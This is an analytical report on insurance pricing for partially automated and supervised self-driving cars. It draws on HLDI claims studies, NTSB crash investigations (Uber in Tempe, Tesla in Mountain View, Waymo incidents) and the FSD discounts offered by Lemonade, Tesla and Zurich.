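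The check also has a weakness, because Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. Suppose a typical Rogue covers 30 of every 100 miles on slow roads, but one with ProPILOT covers only 24 because its owner bought the system for long motorway trips. The ProPILOT car's slow-road crash rate per 100 miles of all driving would be 20% lower even if the car were no safer. Its motorway crash rate would look too high for the same reason, so the analysis would understate any benefit of ProPILOT there. But this could explain the whole 43% reduction only if owners with ProPILOT did a 43% smaller share of their driving on slow roads, which seems unlikely.

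Cicchino analysed only lane departures for the BMWs because of the difference in emergency braking. Cars with partial automation had 11% fewer than cars with lane departure prevention alone, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 32% fewer to 17% more.

### Better headlights

Cicchino also compared the Rogue's lane departures on limited-access roads in darkness and daylight. In the dark, cars with ProPILOT had 43% fewer than cars with lane departure prevention alone. In daylight the reduction was only 13%, according to *ADAS and Automated Driving* (2025), a presentation to US insurance regulators by HLDI's Matt Moore. There is no obvious reason why partial automation would reduce lane departures three times as much at night.

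Headlights are a more plausible explanation. IIHS rated the headlights on some Rogues of those years poor and those on others acceptable. Nissan's marketing materials indicated that the 2018 and 2019 cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better headlights. Buyers who paid for a higher trim level may therefore have got both partial automation and better headlights, and a simple comparison would attribute the effect of the headlights to the automation.

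Headlights can't explain all of the reduction in crashes. IIHS estimates that cars with acceptable headlights have about 15% fewer single-vehicle crashes at night than cars with poor ones. Even if every car with ProPILOT had the better headlights and every other car had the worse ones, adjusting for the difference would only lower the night-time reduction from 43% to about 33%. Headlights should also matter less in rear-end crashes, because a driver can see the tail lights of the vehicle ahead. Cicchino says the cause of the lower crash rates is unknown and suggests that buyers' driving habits may have contributed.

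An insurer's own data can be misleading in the same way. If its customers with partial automation have fewer claims, it should check whether they also have fewer claims in situations where the system is rarely on, and whether their cars differ in other equipment. Otherwise it might give a discount for the software when the reduction in claims is due to better headlights or more careful owners.

### When the machine overrides the human

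The clearest savings in HLDI's data come from features that reverse the roles of human and machine. With automatic emergency braking, the human drives and the software intervenes if a crash is imminent. In the loss model, *f* is now the rate of claims the human would cause alone, *s* is the share that the software prevents, and *u* is the rate of claims caused by unnecessary braking. When a human does the watching, *s* can fall if emergencies are rare because people get bored, but it need not fall when software does the watching.

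Emergency features also run nearly all the time. Moore reports that front crash prevention was switched on in 93% of the cars that researchers checked at dealerships, in both 2018 and 2024. For lane departure systems, the share rose from 51% to 87%. By contrast, drivers have to turn on partial automation each time they want to use it.

Partial automation also has fewer crashes left to prevent, because the same cars already have emergency braking. Cicchino estimates that only 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstates. If drivers used partial automation half the time on those roads, it could prevent at most 3% of crashes, and emergency features already prevent some of those. Emergency braking works less well at high speeds and with lorries and motorcycles. A system that controls the car continuously might help in those conditions,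 but it relies on similar sensors with the same limitations, so the driver still has to handle many of the hardest cases.

The most recent evidence on emergency features comes from HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), which IIHS announced in March 2026. HLDI compared six bundles of features, none of which included lane centring, so the study does not test partial automation.

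Mazdas with only front emergency braking and collision warning had 13% fewer property damage claims than unequipped cars. Those with lane departure prevention, adaptive cruise control and a few other features had 19% fewer. Improved emergency braking that also detects pedestrians raised the reduction to 30%, and the largest bundle, which added automatic braking in reverse, raised it to 39%. According to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), reverse braking helps so much because it prevents low-speed car park collisions, which make up most claims. Lane centring has no effect on these collisions.

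Mazda's Driver Attention Alert is meant to restore the driver's attention rather than override the driver. It looks for signs of fatigue or distraction and suggests taking a break. Cars with the alert and improved braking had 23% fewer property damage claims, compared with 30% fewer for cars with improved braking but without the alert. The alert probably didn't cause claims, since it starts working only after about 20 minutes at 41 to 86 mph, and the cars with it were also newer and differed in other ways. Still, these results give insurers no basis for offering a discount for the alert.

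Emergency features can raise the average cost of a claim while lowering total claim costs. The Brake Report cites an August 2026 analysis by Moore of cars from model years 2017 to 2022. Cars with a bundle of driver assistance features had almost 40% fewer property damage liability claims than otherwise identical cars. The average claim cost about 15% more, but the loss cost was still almost 30% lower. A likely reason for the higher average is that the features mostly prevent cheap, low-speed crashes, so the remaining claims are more expensive. Expensive sensors on the insured car can't explain the increase, because this cover pays for damage to other people's property.

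### Newer cars and Teslas

The BMWs and Nissans in these studies date from 2013 to 2019, and Cicchino warns that their systems were early designs. Later systems may perform better, but HLDI has published little evidence on whether they do. Moore's 2025 presentation also listed claims results for Cadillac's CT6 with Super Cruise, Audi's Traffic Jam Assist and the Tesla Model 3, but those cars were from model years 2017 to 2020. The announcements IIHS (2026) published between May and October include no new claims study of partial automation.

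One older study, which compared Tesla Model S cars from 2014 to 2016, did find a reduction in claims. According to CollisionWeek's *HLDI Reports Tesla Model S with Advanced Features Have Fewer Physical Damage* (2018), the car's crash avoidance features together reduced claims for damage and injuries to other people. Autopilot reduced only collision claims, not the liability claims that emergency features usually reduce. In March 2024, IIHS president David Harkey told Reuters that claims data showed no reduction from partial automation systems, according to Claims Journal.

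Moore compared the 2019 Model 3 with other manufacturers' midsize luxury four-door cars from the same year. He then narrowed the group to cars costing between $35,000 and $60,000, then to those with standard emergency braking, and finally to those without lane-steering features. Each step removes one difference, but the Model 3 still differs from the remaining cars in its electric motor, repair costs and buyers. Tesla also updates the software in cars it has already sold, so the model year does not show which software version a car was running.

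More data may not solve this problem, because HLDI's method compares cars with and without a feature, and cars without it become scarce as manufacturers make it standard. In the Mazda study, so few of the newer cars lacked the improved emergency braking that HLDI could estimate its effect on injury claims only very roughly. If lane centring becomes standard too, insurers will have to compare automated and manual driving in the same car.

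## Crash investigations: late, mistaken and remote interventions

Accident investigators can use vehicle logs, cabin video and phone records to reconstruct what the person at the wheel was doing just before a crash, which claims totals do not show. In the United States, the most thorough reconstructions come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that looks for causes and does not assign blame. US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, but underwriters can still learn from them.

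### Tempe, March 2018: a safety driver who looked up too late

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Uber's software had been driving for 19 minutes, with a safety driver at the wheel. The table shows the last six seconds before the crash, using data from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

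| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | Had not yet detected Herzberg | Looked down |
| 5.6 | 44 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
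| 1.5 | 44 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and suppressed braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | 41 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengaged when the driver took the wheel | Began to steer |

The driver first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

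Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never identified her as crossing the road. When it detected an imminent collision, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently, and relied on the safety driver to act in the meantime. The car gave no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision altogether, which was no longer possible.

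Uber had accepted a weaker emergency response because a human was there to cover for it. In the loss model, the safety driver's presence had therefore raised *f*, the rate of claims that the system would cause alone. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with that braking switched on, assuming perfect sensors. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

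Phone records show that the safety driver was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. That leaves little margin, since the mean takeover time in experiments was 2.72 seconds, usually with a takeover request to prompt the driver. Attention would probably have prevented the collision. Even a late reaction would have helped, because full braking half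 a second before impact would have cut the speed from 39 mph to about 30.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the driver that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. An insurer who had tested her with takeover requests might therefore have found nothing wrong. But before the fatal impact, the system gave no signal until 0.2 seconds were left, so a timely response depended on whether she was watching the road.

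The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person. The cars had cabin cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviews found 18 operators breaking the phone policy, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's footage, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. An underwriter could have learned very little from her clean disciplinary record, because Uber so rarely checked what its operators were doing.

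Uber's training course for drivers lasted at least three weeks and included motorised pedestrian dummies, some of which crossed away from a crosswalk. The company had prepared its drivers for the hazard that its software could not handle, but did little to make sure they were watching for it.

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second pause and limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In Uber's simulation of the crash, its software from September 2018 would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

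Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Smart Cities Dive. In September 2020 the state charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

### Mountain View, March 2018: an error the driver had corrected before

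Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit the end of a concrete barrier on a motorway in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes the sequence of events.

About 170 metres from the barrier and 5.9 seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left out of its lane into the triangle of road between the motorway and an exit. Two seconds later, the car was in the middle of the triangle. It no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the 75 mph the driver had set. It was travelling at 71 mph when it crashed. The driver neither braked nor steered. The car gave no collision warning and its emergency braking did not activate, because Tesla had designed both to recognise vehicles rather than barriers.

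The driver had a game open on his phone, which was using data at a rate consistent with play, but investigators could not establish whether he was holding the phone. The car monitored his attention by measuring the force of his hands on the steering wheel. At that speed, behind another vehicle on a divided road, it would show its first alert only after three minutes without any force, while the fatal error took less than six seconds.

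The car's logs also record two successful interventions. On 27 February and 19 March, apparently at the same place, Autopilot steered left and the driver corrected it within two seconds. His hands were on the wheel both times. After the second, he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost led him into the median again. The same driver, facing what looks like the same error, prevented a crash twice but not the third time. An insurer cannot treat *s* as a fixed trait of a driver when it can change this much within a week.

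In *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), a British professional body, disputes parts of the investigation. It argues that "distraction" is the wrong word because it implies that attention briefly left a main task, whereas this driver may have gone long periods without attending to the road. The institute also rejects the NTSB's finding that familiarity with the car played no part, because knowing a system well can lead people to trust it too much.

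The two accounts are more similar than they look, because the NTSB included overreliance on Autopilot in the probable cause. But simple over-trust does not quite fit this driver, who knew about the fault and had complained about it four days earlier. He may have trusted himself to catch it because he had done so before.

The severity of the crash depended on the condition of a crash cushion, which neither the driver nor the software controlled. The cushion normally protects the end of that barrier by collapsing to absorb the force of an impact. Eleven days earlier, a Toyota Prius had hit it at more than 75 mph and the driver had survived, but the state had not yet replaced the crushed cushion. NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived too if the cushion had been working. The same missed intervention could therefore have led to an injury claim instead of a death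 claim.

Tesla later shortened the time before its hands-off alerts. In June 2018, it added an alert that triggers immediately when the car detects unusual lane lines, or finds neither a valid lane nor a vehicle to follow. The NTSB could not say whether these changes would have prevented the crash. California repainted the worn lane lines and added chevrons to the triangle. The NTSB asked the regulator and SAE International to develop standards for monitoring drivers, because force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of attention.

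### Mountain View, October 2018: a takeover that caused a collision

Seven months later in the same city, a Waymo test driver intervened promptly, and the intervention injured a motorcyclist. According to the collision report that Waymo (2018) filed in California, the car was driving itself at about 21 mph in the second lane from the left when a car on its left began moving into that lane to pass a lorry. The test driver took control and steered into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist travelling at about 28 mph had just moved into that lane to overtake, and the motorcycle collided with the Waymo's right rear corner. The motorcyclist went to hospital.

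Waymo's account gives no times in seconds, but the speeds show that the motorcycle was gaining on the car by about three metres every second. Until just before the collision, the motorcycle was directly behind the car, so a driver who had checked the right-hand lane a moment earlier could have found it empty. Most drivers in the simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues skipped the shoulder check before changing lane, which can lead to a collision like this one.

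Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), a post by the company's chief executive, describes a simulation in which the software would have avoided both vehicles by slowing down and moving slightly to one side within its lane. If the simulation is correct, the whole claim belongs in *u*, the claims that interventions cause.

Waymo ran the simulation itself and had an interest in showing that its software drives better than its employee. It did not explain in its post how it modelled the driver on the left, who might have kept moving over. The result is still plausible, because the software was tracking the motorcyclist, whom the test driver had not seen. Waymo said it was always working to improve its testing programme but announced no specific change.

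On the report form, Waymo marked the collision as "conventional" rather than autonomous driving. An insurer who classified crashes by that entry would attribute this one to ordinary human driving and underestimate *u*. Under the five-second rule that Di Lillo and colleagues used, the crash would probably count as supervised automation.

Other takeovers end in a crash but may still save money. NTSB lists an earlier Uber case in which an oncoming vehicle entered the car's lane and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. If the software would have avoided the oncoming vehicle, the damage to the parked car belongs in *u*. If not, the operator exchanged a possible head-on collision for a property damage claim. The two collisions would produce the same number of claims but at very different costs.

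### Remote assistance and remote driving

A remote assistant only advises the software, whereas a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates from somewhere else. Delay is a much greater problem for the remote driver, because video has to reach the driver and a command has to travel back before the car responds. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, in line with the averages companies reported, half a second passes before counting the driver's reaction time. At 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, the car travels about 2.2 metres in that half second. The same delay hardly matters when an assistant is advising the software of a stationary car.

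Both kinds of worker see only what the car's sensors capture and the connection transmits. Waymo's assistants join only when a car sends a request for help, so they may also have to judge a scene without having seen how it developed.

Staffing also limits remote assistance. Suppose that each of Waymo's 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Its 70 assistants would then be busy about 36% of the time. But if a power cut switched off the traffic lights and every car asked at once, the last one would wait about 21 minutes. The request rate and answer time are invented, but the example shows why an average ratio of cars to assistants is a poor guide to delays when many cars need help at once.

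Remote advice can be wrong even when the car is stationary and the weather is clear. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed, the assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. It did not hit anyone. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the order of events but no times in seconds.

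The software had stopped correctly, but the assistant's answer led it to break the law. This kind of mistake adds to *u* if it ends in a collision. The software could have rejected the advice but did not. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not determined why the assistant gave that answer. The vehicles driving past may have made the bus look inactive.

Wrong answers are probably only part of the problem. By December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In response, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that month to update their software, which suggests that it blamed the software for at least some of the passes. The January incident came after the recall, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another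 event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so the cause may remain undetermined into 2027 or later.

The distinction matters for pricing because an update can correct a software error in every car within days. An assistant's wrong answers will remain a risk unless the update also changes when the car contacts the assistant or what the car does with the reply.

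Remote assistants have even less influence over sudden hazards. In Santa Monica, California, in 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. The actions NTSB attributes to the assistant, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb, all came after the impact. Such help may reduce the cost of an injury, but it does not raise *s*.

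Federal crash data cannot yet show how often remote workers contribute to crashes. Teoh and colleagues point out that the reports use a single category for remote driving and remote assistance. In their data, every crash in that category involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since shut down its service. Waymo's driverless crashes all appeared under "none", although Waymo also uses remote assistants. Comparing the two categories would therefore mostly mean comparing Cruise with Waymo.

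### The rescues that nobody investigates

NTSB investigated four crashes of Teslas on Autopilot that occurred between May 2016 and March 2019, including the one in Mountain View. In all four, the driver failed to respond to the hazard. These cases would give a biased estimate of *s*, zero, because they include only drivers who crashed and leave out those who corrected the car in time.

Investigators learned of the Mountain View driver's two successful corrections only because he later died. They looked at 15 days of data, only for the hour when he usually drove to work, and accept that there may have been other incidents outside those hours or days.

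Waymo's figures for Phoenix in 2019 show how large the distortion can be. An investigator who studied only the 19 real contacts would have found two in which the safety driver softened the impact and none in which the driver prevented it. With the simulated contacts included, *s* was 59%.

Case reports probably understate *u* as well. When a needless takeover ends in a minor collision, the crash is recorded as a human driver hitting something, and nobody has much reason to ask what the software would have done. The Austin error became public without a crash partly because the school bus carried cameras that film passing vehicles. A wrong answer at an ordinary junction might leave no record outside the company.

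Severe and unusual crashes also attract more attention than routine ones. Teoh and colleagues warn that these crashes may not be representative of crashes overall, even though two of them, the Tempe crash and one in which a Cruise vehicle dragged a pedestrian, were enough to shut down entire programmes.

One well-documented case can still show that a failure is possible. The Tempe crash showed that a trained safety driver can watch television on a test drive without the employer noticing, which is reason enough for an underwriter to ask a fleet who reviews its cabin video. Estimating how often a failure happens also requires data on the uneventful cases. One wrong answer about a school bus is alarming if assistants answered 50 such questions, but much less so if they answered 50,000.

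## How insurers price miles driven under supervised automation

Lemonade, Tesla's own insurance business and Zurich in Australia now charge less for cars driven partly by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD is a Level 2 system, but it does more than the systems in the HLDI studies. It changes lanes, takes exits and turns at junctions, and it works in towns as well as on motorways.

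HLDI found no clear reduction in claims from adding lane centring to cars that already had emergency braking, so a 50% per-mile discount needs explaining. FSD may be better than those older systems. But automated miles also differ from manual ones in where people drive them and who is at the wheel, and either difference could make the system look safer than it is.

### Half price per mile

Lemonade, a New York insurer, launched its product in Arizona on 26 January 2026. Customers pay a base rate plus a charge for each mile. The discount halves the charge for miles driven with FSD engaged but does not change the base rate, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut*. With the customer's permission, Lemonade gets the mileage through Tesla's data connection, which separates FSD miles from manual ones, so customers don't have to install a device or report their mileage.

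Suppose a customer pays a base rate of $600 a year plus 6 cents a mile. Driving 10,000 miles manually adds $600, for a total of $1,200. If FSD drives half of those miles at half the per-mile rate, the mileage charge falls to $300 + $150 = $450. The customer saves 25% of the mileage charge but only 12.5% of the whole premium. Even a customer who used FSD for every mile would save only 25% of the premium. These rates are invented, but NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* (2026) describes the charge as typically a few cents a mile.

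An FSD subscription cost $99 a month when Lemonade launched its discount, so saving $150 a year would persuade few people to subscribe, and the discount goes mainly to owners who wanted the system anyway.

Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving insurance program with heavy discount expands* (2026) reports that the product reached Oregon about a month after the launch, Indiana and Colorado in June, and Tennessee in August. CollisionWeek reported a launch in Missouri in September. The arithmetic above may not fit all of these states. NerdWallet lists Arizona and Oregon among the places where Lemonade's ordinary car premium depends on mileage, but says that driving behaviour determines it in Colorado, Indiana and Tennessee.

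Lemonade originally required Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's onboard computer. In October, Lemonade (2026) extended the product to older Teslas that run a separate release called FSD V14 Lite. An insurer can't assume that safety figures from the newer cars apply to the older ones, because both the computer and the software differ.

### Tesla gives automated miles a perfect score

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* describes two ways for Tesla Insurance policyholders to save, depending on their state. The simpler one is a discount of up to 10% on certain types of coverage. Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Offers Discount for Full Self-Driving Users* (2025) reported that when the discount began in Arizona and Texas, drivers needed to use FSD for at least half their miles to get the full 10%. The discount doesn't apply to uninsured motorist coverage or to comprehensive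 coverage, which pays for losses such as theft and hail damage.

Lemonade's discount applies to one part of the premium, while Tesla's applies to most of it, so IBTimes UK is not comparing like with like when it calls Lemonade's offer five times more generous. If the eligible covers make up $1,000 of a $1,200 premium, Tesla's discount is worth $100. Lemonade's discount saved the customer in the example $150.

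The other method uses Tesla's Safety Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and helps set the next month's premium. In April 2026, Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026) listed six states where FSD miles count towards it. Tesla's *Safety Score* gives the formula, shown here with rounded numbers:

predicted collisions per million manual miles = 0.328 × 1.259^B × 1.181^D × (five smaller terms)

score = 118.8 − 57.4 × predicted collisions

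B measures hard braking. D measures forced disengagements, in which the car turns off the automation because the driver is not supervising properly. The smaller terms cover aggressive turning, following too closely, late-night driving, speeding and driving without a seatbelt. A driver who does none of these things has 0.328 predicted collisions per million miles and scores 100.

Tesla also gives every FSD mile a score of 100, then averages the two scores, weighted by mileage. The table shows the result for someone who uses FSD for half their miles.

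| Manual score | Predicted collisions per million manual miles | Combined score | Reduction implied for FSD miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 100 | None |
| 90 | 0.50 | 95 | 35% |
| 80 | 0.68 | 90 | 52% |
| 70 | 0.85 | 85 | 61% |

The worse someone drives manually, the more they gain from switching FSD on, though the premium won't necessarily fall in proportion to predicted collisions. A perfect driver gains nothing. Tesla assumes a score of 90 for new customers.

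The formula gives FSD miles a score of 100 however well the driver supervises. Someone who tailgates and speeds when driving manually gets the same 100 as a careful driver, though the two may watch the road quite differently. Forced disengagements are the formula's only direct evidence of poor supervision, and the more a customer uses FSD, the less they lower the combined score. Suppose each day with a forced disengagement adds 1 to D. An otherwise perfect driver who had one every day for a month would have a manual score of 96.6. If FSD drove 90% of that person's miles, the combined score would be 99.7.

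Tesla also excludes the five seconds after a disengagement from the manual score, so drivers are not penalised for braking hard to prevent a crash. But this also excludes swerves that immediately follow needless takeovers, which would be some of the best evidence about *u*, the claims that interventions cause.

Zurich made FSD a rating factor in Australia in September 2026 and now treats owners who use the system as lower-risk customers. It says early data showed fewer accidents on FSD trips than on manual ones, but it has published neither the data nor the size of the discount. Zurich also underwrites Tesla's official insurance in Australia. Alex Morgan, Zurich's head of general insurance, points out that the software does little about hail, theft or a shopping trolley hitting the door, so a sensible discount would not reduce the part of the premium that covers those claims.

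### One price for driver and system

Lemonade co-founder Shai Wininger told Reuters that the system still needs a driver who can intervene, IBTimes UK reports. He said the 50% discount reflects how much a driver improves by using the technology, rather than the technology driving by itself.

Comparing claims from a human driving alone with claims from a human supervising a system is right for this policy, because the customer will always be there. But the comparison doesn't measure how many claims the driver's overrides prevent. Suppose manual driving produces 4 claims per million miles and supervised driving produces 2. The system might cause 2 on its own, with a driver who prevents none of them, or it might cause 20, with a driver who prevents 90%. Both cases deserve a 50% discount today because supervised driving produces half as many claims as manual driving.

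A less attentive driver would affect the two policies differently. If the second driver paid less attention and prevented only 80% of claims, the rate would double to 4 and the entire saving would disappear. In the first case, inattention would not raise the rate. An insurer that knows only the combined rate can't tell which of these policies it has sold. Earlier research gives it reason to worry, since drivers in the Volvo and Tesla trials became inattentive more often over only a month.

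Tesla makes a similar point in *Article 39*, a document supporting its application for European approval. Tesla argues that judging FSD only by how well it performs manoeuvres would be wrong, because its safety also depends on driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over.

Lemonade's presentation to US state legislators, *Insuring Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), was less careful. It starts from the premise that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, notes that Tesla has a self-driving mode, and infers that customers who use it are driving more safely. The best evidence for the premise comes from driverless fleets such as Waymo's. Tesla's FSD needs its own evidence because it runs on different cars and depends on a human supervisor.

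### Motorway miles and town miles

Lemonade's evidence comes from Tesla, which reports 52% fewer crashes with FSD than with manual driving. A simple comparison of crash rates could produce a figure like this even if FSD had no effect on crashes.

Suppose claims run at 1 per million miles on motorways and 4 in towns, and that automation changes neither rate. Drivers like to use it on motorways, so 80% of automated miles but only 30% of manual miles are there. The two rates are then:

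automated: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 claims per million miles

manual: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 claims per million miles

The automated miles look 48% safer, although the system has prevented no crashes. Before crediting the system with lower risk, an analyst has to compare automated and manual miles separately for motorways and towns. This example does not show that Lemonade's discount is mistaken.

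The real difference in road mix is smaller. In 2025, according to the Article 39 document, 63% of FSD miles in North America were on motorways, compared with 46% of manual miles in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. With the same invented claim rates, that mix would produce an apparent cut of 20%. Even if nobody made a claim on a motorway, the cut would be only 32%. The motorway share alone is unlikely to explain Tesla's 52%.

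Slower roads also differ from one another, and only 4% of FSD miles were on local access roads, compared with 11% of manual miles. If each road type is weighted by how often emergency braking activates there in manually driven Teslas, the difference in road mix accounts for a cut of about 15%.

Tesla also separates its results by road type, and the split matters more for the price than the total does. Lemonade quotes a 14% reduction on motorways and a 63% reduction elsewhere, but takes 50% off every FSD mile. If two customers each drive 5,000 motorway miles and 5,000 town miles a year, and one uses FSD only on motorways while the other uses it only in town, both get 25% off the mileage charge. With the same invented claim rates as before, and if Tesla's figures are right, the first customer's expected claims fall by about 3%, because motorway driving produced few claims to begin with, and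 the second customer's fall by about 50%.

An insurer with enough of both kinds of customer can break even. But if most of its customers are commuters who use the system only on motorways, the discount will cost it more than the system saves. Charging by road type as well as by mode would solve this, provided the insurer can get location data and customers accept the tracking.

A price can also stop matching the cost of claims because customers respond to it. In the example where automation changes nothing, automated miles produce about half as many claims as manual miles, so charging half as much for them roughly matches their cost. Suppose the insurer covers a million miles of each kind and collects enough to pay for 4.7 claims, 1.6 from automated miles and 3.1 from manual miles. Drivers then notice the discount and switch the system on everywhere. The same driving still produces 4.7 claims,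 but the insurer charges the automated rate for all 2 million miles and collects enough for only 3.2.

### Careful owners and last-second takeovers

The people who use FSD may also differ from other Tesla owners. Suppose FSD users would have 2 claims per million miles if they drove manually, and other owners have 4. If the system changes nothing, automated miles will still look 50% safer than the other owners' miles. An insurer that already charges FSD users less for their good records and then halves the rate would credit the same careful driving twice, collecting enough to cover 1 claim per million miles while paying for 2.

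Tesla's comparison does not rule this out. Its FSD group includes only cars with Hardware 4, while its manual group is defined by safety features rather than hardware, so the cars may differ in age as well as in who drives them. According to the Article 39 document, the comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. Drivers may avoid using FSD in heavy rain or roadworks, which would leave the hardest miles in the manual group. Tesla describes its results as associations, not causal estimates. Comparing each owner's automated and manual miles on similar roads at similar times would address much of this, though an owner might still take over whenever the driving became difficult.

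Takeovers just before impact can distort a comparison of automated and manual crash rates, even when the drivers and roads are the same. Suppose cars drive 50 million miles in each mode and have 100 crashes in each, so the modes are equally safe. In 40 of the crashes that began under automation, the driver grabs the wheel in the last second. An insurer that classified crashes by who was in control at impact would count 60 automated crashes and 140 manual ones, and would conclude that automation cuts crashes by 57%.

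A reviewer for Teslarati described a takeover of this kind in August 2026. Another car moved into his lane, and FSD began to steer away. He instinctively grabbed the wheel, braked, and straightened the car to avoid the kerb. Afterwards he thought FSD would have avoided both the other car and the kerb, and he wished he had not intervened. If he had hit the kerb, a log of who was in control at impact would have recorded a human driving.

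Counting any crash within a few seconds of a disengagement as automated, as Di Lillo and colleagues did for Waymo, fixes most of the problem while reclassifying little driving time. At the 11 takeovers an hour in the BATON recordings, a five-second window would reclassify about 1.5% of driving time. A 30-second window would catch more delayed consequences of a takeover but reclassify about 9%, including a lot of ordinary manual driving. In its public account of how it tracks miles, Lemonade does not explain how it would classify a crash soon after a disengagement.

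### The dispute over Tesla's figures

When Lemonade announced its product, Insurance Journal (2026) quoted Wininger as saying that Teslas have far fewer accidents when driven with FSD. Tesla's European document goes beyond the figures Lemonade quotes. It reports that Teslas driven with FSD have 40% to 69% fewer major collisions and 48% to 59% fewer minor ones than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road.

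Those ranges include motorways, so they are hard to reconcile with the 14% motorway reduction on Lemonade's website. The two sets of figures may cover different periods, cars or kinds of crash. An insurer would have to work out which set applies to its customers, because motorway discounts of 14% and 40% would produce very different premiums.

Tesla also reports 71% to 90% fewer major collisions with FSD than in Teslas without active safety features, which are mostly early Model S and Model X cars. Tesla says these older cars are more like the average vehicle on the road. They are the wrong comparison for insurance pricing, because a customer who switches FSD off in a modern Tesla still has automatic emergency braking.

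According to the document, Tesla's trained staff tested FSD in Europe with instructions to intervene as little as possible. On local access roads, emergency braking activated 683 times per million miles, compared with 654 for European owners driving manually. In North America, where customers supervised as they saw fit, FSD's rate on such roads was 84% lower than the manual rate. Customers may therefore be preventing many of the system's local-road mistakes by intervening before emergency braking is needed.

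The European figure is only a hint, since it comes from 37 activations in about 54,000 miles, on roads where the system was new. On European motorways, the same staff had 92% fewer activations than manual drivers. Tesla's summary slightly overstates the results. It gives reductions of 77% to 97% for every type of road except local access, but Tesla's own statistical analysis shows 70% for main streets in towns.

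Tesla reports no collisions due to FSD's performance in 793,000 test miles in Europe. Having no such collisions over that distance is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.8 per million miles. Ordinary US drivers have roughly 3.3 property damage claims per million miles, so this result cannot show that FSD is safer than they are.

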